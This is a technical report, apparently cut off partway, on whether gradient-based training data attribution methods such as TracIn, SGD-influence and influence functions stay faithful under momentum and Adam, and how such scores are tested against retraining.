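# Can gradient-based training data attribution stay faithful under adaptive optimizers and clipped objectives?

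## What does an attribution score predict, and where does it assume plain gradient steps?

Training data attribution estimates how individual training examples, or groups of them, changed a trained model's behaviour. Engineers use it to find mislabelled records and to choose data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set). Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) also list copyright disputes and payment for data as uses in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*.

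An attribution method gives each training example an influence score, which estimates the example's effect on a chosen measurement of the model, such as its error on one test question. A score is faithful if it predicts how that measurement would change if the model were retrained without the example. Most methods that scale to large networks compute scores from gradients, and they usually assume that every training step changes the model's parameters by a scalar multiple of the gradient, but large models are seldom trained that way. How much this matters depends on where the assumption enters the derivation.

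### The counterfactual question

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if a given training point had not been there. The direct way to find out is to train twice, with the example and without it, and compare the measurement *f* on the two final models:

$$\text{effect of removing } z = f(\theta_{\text{without } z}) - f(\theta_{\text{with } z})$$

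Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If *f* is an error, a positive effect means the model gets worse without the example, so the example was helping. Measuring these effects requires a separate retraining for each example, which Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, called demanding even for about 100 examples.

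Gradient-based methods avoid the retraining by treating removal as a continuous change in an example's weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) gives every training example a weight and treats the learning algorithm as a function from the weights to the final parameters. Each weight is 1 in ordinary training, and removing an example lowers its weight to 0. A gradient-based method estimates the slope of the measurement with respect to that weight at 1 and extrapolates along it to 0.

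The learning algorithm in that definition includes the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, so a score that is right for one optimizer may be wrong for another, even on the same dataset. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) estimated the value of each example by retraining, once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the plain method) and once with Adam, a popular adaptive optimizer. The two sets of values correlated at only about 0.06, though noise in the retraining estimates may account for part of the disagreement.

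"Without this example" is also ambiguous. It can mean removing the example from the dataset, so that training never includes it, or dropping it from one update of a particular run and replaying the rest of that run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies removal from the dataset and averages over random choices such as batch order, because the effect on any single run can be noisy and idiosyncratic. The replayed run goes back to Hara and colleagues, who kept the starting point and the batches the same except for the dropped example. As *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out, such a replay does not change the source of later data. That is reasonable for a fixed dataset, but much less so for a system that generates its own training data. Researchers test scores against both kinds of removal, mostly with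 the linear datamodeling score for datasets and trajectory-specific leave-one-out for single updates.

### The gradient-dot score

Training works on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on one example. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At each step SGD draws a small random group of examples, called a minibatch, averages their gradients and moves the parameters the opposite way. The learning rate η sets the length of the move. With *b* examples in the batch $B_t$ at step *t*, the update is

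$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t)$$

Now take a measurement *f*, say the loss on a test example. For a small move of the parameters, the change in *f* is close to the dot product of the gradient of *f* with the move (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). Putting the SGD update in place of the move gives

$$f(\theta_t) - f(\theta_{t+1}) \approx \frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla \ell(z,\theta_t)$$

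The right-hand side is a sum with one term per example. Each term, called the gradient-dot score, is that example's share of the drop in test loss. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds up this score over all the steps in which an example took part and calls the total TracIn. The score is positive when the training and test gradients point roughly the same way, so that a step on the training example lowers the test loss, and negative when the step raises it.

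TracIn estimates how much each training example changed the test loss. If each step used a single example, we could credit that example with the whole change in test loss at that step, and the credits would add up exactly to the total fall in loss over training. With a minibatch, there is no obvious way to divide one change in loss among many examples, so TracIn uses a linear approximation to divide it. Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in test loss at individual steps, so it works well over one small SGD step.

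Retracing every step is impractical in a long run, so Garima and colleagues also proposed a version that uses only *k* saved copies of the model, or checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(z,\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla f(\theta_{t_i})$$

This version scores every training example at every checkpoint, even if no nearby batch contained it. Identical examples therefore get identical scores, which the step-by-step version does not guarantee.

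Scores in this family are still widely used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, introduces TracIn through a single SGD update. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) examines LESS, which keeps the top-scoring 5% of a data pool for fine-tuning. LESS replaces the dot product with a cosine to stop long answers from dominating through the size of their gradients. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the score to PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

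Garima and colleagues state explicitly that TracIn explains how the test loss changed during training, not what would happen if an example were dropped and the model retrained. They thought the retraining question was the inferior one when a dataset holds near copies, because deleting one copy probably changes nothing even if the copies together matter a great deal. That is a fair objection to leave-one-out as a measure of importance. But anyone who uses scores to decide what to delete is asking the retraining question, and Bae and colleagues call TracIn's connection to it unclear. One reason, which the derivation shows, is that the score records only the change in *f* at the example's own step. Training then continues from slightly different parameters, and later steps alter the effect.

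### Following the push through later steps

Hara and colleagues followed the effect to the end of the run, in a quantity they called SGD-influence. Suppose example *z* appears once, at step *s*, and compare the actual run with a replay that leaves it out. Right after step *s* the parameters of the replay differ from the actual ones by

$$\delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla \ell(z,\theta_s)$$

This is the initial push. From then on both runs use the same batches, but they compute gradients at slightly different points. The Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Across a small gap δ the two gradients differ by about *H*δ. The next step subtracts η times that difference from the gap:

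$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \delta_t - \eta_t H_t \delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every later step multiplies the gap by another factor of this kind. After *T* steps in all, the predicted effect of the removal on the measurement is

$$f(\theta'_T) - f(\theta_T) \approx \nabla f(\theta_T)^\top (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla \ell(z,\theta_s)$$

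with θ′ for the replayed run. If the example appears in several epochs (full passes through the data), Hara and colleagues add up the effects of its appearances. Researchers call the general approach unrolled differentiation, because it differentiates the final model through the sequence of updates that produced it.

A model with one parameter illustrates the difference from TracIn. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the curvature (the one-dimensional Hessian) is 2 everywhere, the example's gradient is 1 and the batch size is 1. Leaving the example out shifts the parameter by 0.1, and the gradient-dot estimate includes only this shift. Each later step multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so three more steps shrink it to 0.08, 0.064 and then 0.0512. The gradient-dot estimate is almost twice the final gap.

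In a real network, later training steps scale each example's effect by a factor that depends on its direction, so the ranking of examples can change. A uniform factor would preserve the ranking, which would be enough for most users. Suppose two examples each push the parameters by 0.1, one along a direction of curvature 2 and the other along a flat direction. After 30 more steps, the first push has shrunk to about 0.0001 and the second is still 0.1, but a gradient-dot score computed at the original step can rate the two examples equally. Where the curvature is negative, as it can be in a neural network, the push grows. With curvature −2 the factor is 1.2 per step, so three steps turn 0.1 into about 0.17.

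The Hessian in each factor comes from the batch at that step, so how much of an early update's effect remains also depends on later data. Wang and colleagues approximate the Hessian with products of gradients, and in the resulting formula an early example loses influence when later examples have similar gradients. For example, a document about quantum computing matters less to the final model if more documents on the subject follow than if it stays one of the few. They also applied the method to Pythia-410M, an open language model, trained on 1% of the Pile, a public text collection. Estimated influence was high in a very brief opening phase, low through a long middle stretch, and then rose again towards the end. These estimates come from the formula and not from retraining, so they depend on the formula's assumptions.

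To compute the scores, Hara and colleagues save the parameters, batch and learning rate of every step, then work backwards from the gradient of *f* at the end of training. They multiply it by one factor at a time and take the dot product of the result with each example's gradient when they reach a step that used that example. The procedure needs only the Hessian's product with a vector, not the full Hessian, and computing that product takes about as much computation as a gradient.

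The multiplication rule is exact when the loss is quadratic, because the Hessian is then the same everywhere. Otherwise it is an approximation. For non-convex losses (those with more than one valley), Hara and colleagues proved an error bound that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues derived a bound that does not depend on the number of steps, but it requires a suitably small, decreasing learning rate and some further assumptions. Neither bound determines how large the error is in a particular network.

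### The classical influence function

An older approach from statistics skips the path and looks only at where training ends. Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning. Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over *n* examples, and suppose there is only one such minimum. Give example *z* a little extra weight and the minimum moves, at a rate of $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)$, where *H* is now the Hessian of the average loss at θ*. Removing the example amounts to an extra weight of −1/*n*, so the predicted change in the measurement is

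$$f(\theta^*_{-z}) - f(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)$$

With curvature 2 and an example gradient of 1, leaving the example out shifts the parameter by 0.5/*n*. The unrolled view gives the same answer if gradient descent runs for a long time near the minimum, with the whole dataset in every batch. At a learning rate of 0.1, leaving the example out adds a push of 0.1/*n* at every step, and every later step multiplies each earlier push by 0.8. The pushes add up to 0.1/*n* × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.5/*n*. This total doesn't depend on the learning rate or the path.

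Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, and that the parameters sit at its minimum. Neural networks have no unique minimum, and engineers often stop training well before reaching any. Koh and Liang knew this and reported that the scores could still be informative on non-convex models. But the formula doesn't account for the optimizer or for when an example appeared in training. Wang and colleagues note that it gives two identical examples the same score even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end.

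### Linearity in the gradient

TracIn and SGD-influence do follow the training path, and both rely on the SGD update being linear in the gradient. The update is a sum of one contribution per example, each equal to that example's gradient multiplied by the same factor, η/*b*. Leaving one example out of the batch therefore changes the updated parameters by exactly η/*b* times that example's gradient.

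Suppose a batch holds two examples with gradients 1 and 3, and the learning rate is 0.1. The step has length 0.1 × (1 + 3)/2 = 0.2. Without the first example it has length 0.15, a difference of 0.05. Change the other gradient from 3 to 300 and the difference is still 0.05. What an example contributes to the step does not depend on its companions. (This follows Hara and colleagues in still dividing by the original batch size after the removal. A pipeline that averaged over the remaining examples would change their contributions too.)

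For SGD, deleting an example from the batch is the same as shifting the parameters by its scaled gradient. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this equivalence as the step that the SGD-influence derivation depends on. TracIn also needs linearity to split a step into shares. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) add the condition that there is no momentum, so one step affects the next only through the parameters. The initial shift then fully captures the removal, and its later effect can be computed by multiplying that shift by the right factors.

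Garima and colleagues wrote that the one-step formula should change for optimizers such as Adam, but they expected the checkpoint version to keep its form. In one demonstration, they applied the checkpoint version to a house-price model trained with Adam. Hammoudeh and Lowd thought that the TracIn estimator would have to change significantly. In 2026, Deng and colleagues wrote that existing trajectory-based methods still derive their scores for SGD, while engineers train modern models almost universally with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

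Momentum, Adam's scaling, gradient clipping and clipped objectives are all common in training, and all violate the assumption of plain gradient steps. The first three change how gradients become a step. A clipped objective, such as PPO's, acts earlier by changing the loss from which gradients are computed.

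## How can a score be tested against retraining?

Most of the evidence on whether scores stay faithful under different optimizers comes from two retraining tests. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO) replays a single run without one example in one update, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses models retrained without random subsets of the data. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other, so a reported correlation means little unless we know what the researchers removed and from which run.

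### Dropping one example from one update

Suppose example *z* is in the batch at step *s* of a run that ends at parameters $\theta_T$. The replay leaves *z* out of update *s*, then takes every later step on the same batches with the same learning rates, and ends at $\theta'_T$. The TSLOO of *z* at step *s* is

$$\text{TSLOO}_s(z) = f(\theta'_T) - f(\theta_T)$$

Wang and colleagues gave the quantity its current name.

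The definition of TSLOO does not require SGD. In a run with Adam, leaving out the example also changes Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square, and the replay carries those changes into later steps. TSLOO is therefore a fair reference for comparing a score derived for SGD with one derived for Adam.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, in *dattri-LLM*, a paper describing a software library for attribution. They trained the model further on 512 short passages in 16 AdamW updates. Then they replayed the training 50 times, each time without one randomly chosen passage, and measured the change in loss on 64 held-out passages. For each held-out passage, they correlated the 50 scores with the 50 measured changes, then averaged the 64 correlations. Deng and colleagues used the same design with 200 removed examples for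 small image classifiers and 50 for language models.

### Removing random subsets

LDS comes from *TRAK* (2023), which also introduced an attribution method of that name. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, set out the procedure as follows:

1. Draw *m* random subsets $R_1, \dots, R_m$ of the training data, all of the same size (1% of the examples, for instance).
2. Train a model without each subset and record the measurement.
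3. Predict the effect of each removal from the scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

For the scores in this report the prediction is a sum. With *s*(*z*) for the predicted effect of removing *z*, and ρ for the rank correlation,

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\Big[\textstyle\sum_{z\in R_j} s(z)\Big]_{j=1}^m,\ \Big[f(\theta_{\text{without }R_j}) - f(\theta)\Big]_{j=1}^m\right)$$

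If a subset holds three examples with scores 0.02, 0.01 and −0.005, the predicted change is their sum, 0.025. Each test example has its own LDS, and papers usually report the average.

The rank correlation is Spearman's, which compares only the order of two lists. Suppose there are five subsets with predicted ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and measured ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 4. With *n* items and no ties, the formula is

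$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times 4}{5\times 24} = 0.8$$

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The 0.8 is weaker evidence than it looks, because 8 of the 120 possible orderings of five subsets do at least as well, so a random ranking has a 1 in 15 chance of reaching it.

Because LDS depends only on order, a method can score high and still be wrong about the size of every effect. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of two older methods before plotting them, because the raw values had the wrong order of magnitude. Such errors don't matter for choosing which examples to drop, but they do matter for predicting how much the loss will rise.

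### What exactly does the test remove?

Many methods are worse at predicting the effect of removing one example than the effect of removing a group. For one method on one small digit classifier, *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.022 with leave-one-out effects and an LDS of 0.49. In the *dattri* (2024) library's benchmarks, no method did well on leave-one-out for a small neural network either. A likely reason is noise from retraining. If the effects of individual examples add up, the spread in effects between random subsets of 500 examples is about 22 times (the square root of 500) the spread between single examples, while the retraining noise stays the same.

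A group test also assumes that removing a set of examples has roughly the same effect as removing each member alone and adding up the effects. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), another attribution library, states this assumption explicitly. Near copies violate it, but LDS rarely detects this, because a random 1% subset contains both copies of a pair only about once in 10,000 draws. LDS therefore provides little evidence about removing a coherent group, such as everything by one author. LDS also depends on the size of the subsets. Ilyas and Engstrom found that their own method's LDS was near 1 when they dropped 1% of the data and fell as they dropped up to 20%, because a slope measured at the full dataset predicts less accurately as more data is removed.

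Wang and colleagues drop the example from a single iteration, whereas Hara and colleagues drop it wherever it appears. The two tests are the same in a one-epoch run. In a three-epoch run, an example dropped only from the first epoch still appears twice more, and the model may learn from it then. For someone who wants their data deleted, the relevant effect is that of removing all three appearances. Adding up three separate TSLOO values only approximates this effect, because dropping the first appearance changes the model's parameters when the example next appears.

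**The same run or the average over new runs.** Training depends on random choices, mainly the initial parameters and the order of the data. A fixed-run test keeps these choices and measures how this particular model would have differed. An average-run test makes them afresh and measures the mean effect. Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two sources of error in a prediction $\hat f$ of the measurement *f* on a given dataset:

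$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

The expectation is over the random choices. A better method can reduce the first term. The second term is the variation between runs on identical data, so no method that uses only the dataset can reduce it. Fixing the random choices makes the second term zero.

Variation between runs also limits the correlation that a score can reach in average-run tests. Suppose the true average effects of the subsets vary as much as the noise between runs. Even a perfect predictor of the average effect would then correlate with the measurements at only about 0.71 if the test trained one model per subset, and at 0.91 if it averaged over five. *TRAK* reports the same pattern, with lower scores when the test used one model per subset than when it averaged over five.

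The right target depends on the use. An engineer investigating a deployed model's behaviour needs predictions for the fixed run, while one buying data for a future model needs the average over runs. Perfect fixed-run predictions, repeated over many runs, would also give the average, but the average doesn't determine the result of a single run. The difference is large in practice. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between the rankings of the same text blocks in different runs.

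A fixed-run test also needs to keep the other training examples in their original batches. Deleting a row from the dataset and shuffling again with the same seed can put them into entirely different batches, so the replay should leave the tested example in its slot and give it weight zero.

The replay can cover the whole run, or it can begin at a saved checkpoint and cover only the next stretch of training. Lee and colleagues replayed short windows for a model with 86 million parameters. An exact differentiation method reached an LDS of 0.90 to 0.99 on short windows with large batches, but a numerically stabilised version of it reached only about 0.2 over the full run of 30,518 steps. A high correlation on a short window is therefore not enough to show that a method is accurate over a full run. The GPT-2 test of Liu and colleagues is also short, because the entire fine-tuning run it covers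 has only 16 updates.

### The limit set by the hardware

A replay with nothing removed should reproduce the original run exactly. On a graphics processor (GPU) it often doesn't, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because the format cannot represent −99,999,999 and rounds it to −100,000,000. A GPU adds numbers in thousands of parallel threads, and the order of the additions can change from run to run.

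The discrepancies start tiny and grow during training. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 training runs of a small graph network with nondeterministic operations produced 1,000 different sets of weights. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) fixed the initial weights and batch order of an image classifier. The standard deviation of its test loss was still more than 80% of its value when both varied.

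This can invalidate a TSLOO test, because the effect of one example may be smaller than the difference between two supposedly identical replays. No score can predict that difference, so even a perfect score would correlate poorly with the measurements. Liu and colleagues therefore used full 32-bit precision and deterministic GPU routines, and switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Deterministic operations increased the graph network's training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out that such settings do not remove differences between GPU types, so a replay on a newer chip may diverge from the original.

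With these precautions the noise seems manageable. Deng and colleagues found that hardware error was small compared with the other errors in their scores. But the effect of removing data can also be small. In the last of four windows that Lee and colleagues tested on a larger model, removing 1% of the blocks changed the loss by only about 0.000006 (one standard deviation), while the numerical precision was about 0.000001. Replaying the run once with nothing removed takes little compute and shows the noise level before one interprets the results.

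### Evidence that falls short of retraining

Retraining hundreds of models takes a lot of compute, so many papers use less demanding tests, such as checking a score against the effect of a single training step. Garima and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.978 for TracIn on this kind of test, which leaves out the later steps. A method built from steps has to be accurate for one step, but that isn't enough to show that its scores predict the results of retraining. Lee and colleagues scored blocks with the gradient-dot product at a single checkpoint and tested the scores on the same retrained models as the exact method. The gradient-dot scores had an LDS near zero, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for the exact method.

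Other papers use the scores for a practical task and measure the outcome. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, on general instructions, with dialogue summarisation as the target task. At every step, they dropped the half of the batch with the lowest gradient-dot scores against an example of the target task. The best variant reached a perplexity of 5.11 on the target task, compared with 6.31 for training on all the data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

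The gain does not show that the gradient-dot scores were right. Training used AdamW and gradient clipping, and the plain gradient-dot score does not account for either. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, since training on everything overfits to off-target data and selection limits this. They did not compare selection with dropping half of each batch at random. The best variant also ranked examples separately for each layer, so it could drop an example in one layer and keep it in another. Retraining without an example removes it from every layer, so the gain can't be evidence that the scores predict retraining.

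A random control makes such an experiment more informative. Quirke and colleagues removed the 10% of training tokens (pieces of text) that their scores marked as most important for a biosecurity test. The model's loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This is good evidence that the top of the ranking contains tokens that matter. The experiment doesn't test the order within the top 10% or anything about the other 90%, and a filter that recognised biology might have done as well. Quirke and colleagues also describe work that used attribution to filter out data behind harmful model behaviour, which worked as well as, and sometimes better than, using a classifier that detects harmful text. Such a classifier doesn't estimate influence, so filtering can succeed without faithful scores.

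Finding mislabelled examples has the same weakness, since wrong labels tend to produce large gradients and a score can find them by gradient size alone. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) says that task-based measures only partly capture attribution quality, though it also says that retraining tests take too much compute for routine tuning. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared methods on data selection, toxicity filtering and tracing facts to their sources. No method won on all three, and the results depended on how they designed each task. A gain on the task is reason enough to use a score for someone who only wants a better model, but it doesn't show what would have happened without a given example.

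The brittleness test uses retraining but checks only the top of the ranking. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes it as counting how many of the highest-scoring examples one must remove before a prediction flips.

### Reading the numbers

Percentage improvements can mislead when the baseline is close to zero. Deng and colleagues report that accounting for AdamW improved the correlation with TSLOO by 500% on one image classifier, from 0.015 to 0.090, and by 10% on another, from 0.715 to 0.786. The absolute gains are almost the same (0.075 and 0.071), and a score with a correlation of 0.09 is still nearly useless for ranking examples.

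A correlation is less precise when fewer models are retrained. The two full-run correlations of Lee and colleagues, 0.217 and 0.168, each come from 12 subsets and have p-values of 0.50 and 0.60, so an unrelated score would land at least that far from zero half the time or more. By the usual approximation, each result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.7. With 50 removed examples, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Averaging over many test examples reduces this noise less than one might hope, because they all share the same 50 removals.

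Correlations with different targets can't be compared. The table shows results for four methods on GPT-2. The TSLOO figures come from Liu and colleagues, and the LDS figures come from Quirke and colleagues, who retrained 400 models. Both groups ran the methods in the Bergson library and fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

| Method | How it works | Correlation with TSLOO | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | differentiates exactly through the whole run | 0.833 | 0.983 |
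| SOURCE | approximates the run in a few segments | 0.773 | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | influence function with an approximate Hessian | 0.681 | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | influence function with compressed gradients | 0.523 | 0.184 |

The four methods rank in the same order in both columns, but three of them score much higher on TSLOO, while MAGIC scores higher on LDS. The experiments also differ in batch size, a small constant inside Adam, and other settings, so the choice of test alone doesn't explain the gap between the EK-FAC figures. Nor does that gap show that one group found a much better version of the method. Comparisons within a column are informative because all the methods there are tested on the same removals.

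## What do momentum and Adam do to one example's contribution?

With plain SGD, a training example adds its scaled gradient to a single step, whereas momentum spreads this contribution over many later steps. Adam also divides each coordinate of the step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, which includes the example's own gradient. Leaving out one example therefore changes both the direction and size of later steps.

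### Momentum delays the push

Let $g_t$ be the batch gradient at step *t*, the average of the gradients of the examples in the batch. An optimizer with momentum moves along a running average $m_t$ of these gradients:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t m_t$$

The number β₁, usually 0.9, is the fraction of the old average kept at each step. Some implementations omit the factor 1 − β₁, which amounts to a larger learning rate.

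If example *z* is missing from the batch at step *s*, the batch gradient loses $q = \nabla\ell(z,\theta_s)/b$. The running average loses only (1 − β₁)*q* at that step, β₁(1 − β₁)*q* at the next, and so on. With a constant learning rate and no curvature, the parameters have shifted by η(1 − β₁ᵏ)*q* after *k* steps, counting step *s*. At β₁ = 0.9, the shift after one step is 10% of the η*q* that plain SGD would give, rising to 65% after ten steps and 90% after 22. A common shorthand for this delay is about 1/(1 − β₁) steps, or ten here.

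Only 10% of the contribution from an example in the last batch reaches the weights, because training stops while the rest is still in the running average. The SGD formula counts the full contribution. In a run of 16 updates, less than half of the contribution from each of the last six batches reaches the weights, so the error affects a large part of the data.

Curvature complicates this, because the gap between the two runs now has two parts. Besides the parameter gap δ there is a gap Δ*m* in the running average, and each feeds the other:

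$$\Delta m_t = \beta_1\,\Delta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)H_t\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta_t\,\Delta m_t$$

In the earlier one-parameter example (learning rate 0.1, curvature 2, gradient 1), leaving the example out of an SGD run opened a gap of 0.1, which shrank to 0.051 over three more steps. With momentum of 0.9, the gap starts at 0.01 and grows to 0.033 over the same three steps. It peaks near 0.046 after five more steps, then falls, changes sign by the 24th step, and later reaches about −0.013. The SGD formula predicts a small positive gap throughout, so it has the wrong sign while the gap is negative, even with the right Hessian.

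Momentum keeps the update linear because each step is a weighted sum of past gradients, so an example's contribution to a step still doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch. A score can account for momentum by tracking the running average of gradients along with the parameters, but Adam's scaling is harder to account for.

### Adam's scaling can reverse a ranking

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, kept the running average $m_t$ and added a second one, of the squared gradient:

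$$v_t=(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2+\beta_2 v_{t-1}$$

$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

All operations apply to each coordinate separately, and *t* starts at 1. *m* is the first moment and *v* is the second moment, with β₂ as its survival fraction. Both averages start at zero, so their early values are too small. Dividing by 1 − βᵗ corrects for this. The constant ε prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

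Multiplying every gradient in the run by ten leaves Adam's updates unchanged, apart from the effect of ε, because the factor cancels between numerator and denominator. An example's effect depends on how large its gradient is compared with the usual gradient in the same coordinate.

Suppose for now that the denominator is fixed. An example's score is then the dot product of the validation gradient with the example's gradient after Adam's division. Take two parameters whose root second moments $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are 1 and 0.01, and a validation gradient of (1, 1):

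| Training example | Gradient | Plain dot product | Adam-scaled dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (1, 0) | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| *b* | (0, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.05/0.01 = 5 |

Example *a*'s plain score is twenty times *b*'s. Scaling reverses the order and makes *b*'s score five times *a*'s, because *b*'s gradient is small but five times the usual size for its coordinate. Scaling can also change a score's sign. A third example with gradient (1, −0.05) has a plain score of 0.95, which marks it as helpful, and a scaled score of 1 − 5 = −4, which marks it as harmful.

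Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) use this fixed-denominator form of the score in *OptiSelect* to choose training data during a run. They note that it favours examples with large gradients in rarely active coordinates. Such a coordinate might correspond to an unusual word or a rare format.

### The example is also in the denominator

The denominator isn't fixed, because the example's gradient also enters *v*. Suppose example *b* were alone in its batch and the root second moment were 0.01 before the step. With β₂ = 0.95, the example's gradient would raise the root second moment to about 0.015 and lower the example's score from 5 to 3.4. With β₂ = 0.999, the score would fall only to about 4.9.

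Deng and colleagues separate the two routes by differentiating the Adam update with respect to the example's weight. In one coordinate, ignoring ε, the parameter gap right after step *s* is approximately

$$\delta_{s+1} \approx \eta_s\left[\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^s}\,\frac{q}{\sqrt{\hat v_s}} \;-\; \frac{1-\beta_2}{1-\beta_2^s}\,\frac{\hat m_s\, g_s\, q}{\hat v_s^{3/2}}\right]$$

The β₁ term captures the example's effect through the first moment, since removing the example takes its contribution out of the numerator. The β₂ term captures its effect through the second moment, since removing the example usually makes the denominator smaller and the step longer. The two terms have opposite signs whenever the batch gradient points the same way as the running average. The second-moment term includes $g_s$, the gradient of the whole batch, so an example's contribution now depends on the other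 examples in its batch.

After step *s*, both changes persist in the optimizer's running averages. The change in *m* fades over about 1/(1 − β₁) steps and the change in *v* over about 1/(1 − β₂), which is 20 steps at β₂ = 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999. Deng and colleagues used a β₂ of 0.95 for their image classifiers and 0.999 for a Llama model. *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of language model architectures, uses 0.95.

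If a coordinate's gradient is the same at every step, Adam moves it by one learning rate per step, whatever the gradient's size. Leaving out an example that supplied part of one batch gradient lowers the numerator, which slightly shortens the next ten or so steps. It also lowers the denominator, which slightly lengthens steps over a longer period. To first order and without curvature, the two effects eventually cancel, so the net shift in the coordinate returns to zero. At β₂ = 0.95, the net shift never exceeds about 26% of the shift that a fixed denominator implies, and it nearly vanishes after 60 steps. At β₂ = 0.999, it reaches almost all of that shift and takes about 3,000 steps to fade.

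In a coordinate where the gradient keeps changing sign, later values of the running average $\hat m$ are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so an example's effects through the second-moment path largely cancel. Kingma and Ba call $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ a signal-to-noise ratio. The second-moment path matters most where this ratio is far from zero, or where one batch had an unusually large gradient.

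An unusually large gradient can affect a training run mainly through Adam's denominator. Suppose a coordinate's root second moment is 0.01 and one example produces a batch gradient of 1 there, with β₂ = 0.999. The root second moment jumps to 0.033, so any later gradient moves that coordinate about 3.3 times less. After 1,000 more steps, the root second moment is still 0.022. Leaving the example out would have made those later steps larger, so part of its influence is to shrink the updates from later examples. No dot product with the example's own gradient at step *s* can include this effect, because it depends on gradients that come later.

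Extrapolating from the slope at full weight also underestimates such a large change, because the denominator depends on the square of the gradient. Here, removing the training example raises the multiplier $1/\sqrt{v}$ from 30 to 100, but extrapolation gives only 58.

In a short run, each batch affects the second moment much more than it would in a long run with the same β₂. Kingma and Ba show that as β₂ approaches 1, the corrected average $\hat v_t$ becomes the plain average of all squared gradients so far. At step 64 with β₂ = 0.999, the current batch has a weight of about 1/62 in $\hat v_t$, compared with 1/1,000 in a long run. Deng and colleagues' Llama test has 64 updates (512 examples in batches of eight), and most retraining tests are similarly short. The relative size of the two paths may therefore differ between these tests and full-scale pretraining.

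Deng and colleagues point out that under AdamW, unlike SGD, shifting the parameters at step *s* cannot replace deleting the example, because the shift leaves both running averages unchanged. An exact treatment has to remove the example from the gradient and then track *m*, *v* and θ together.

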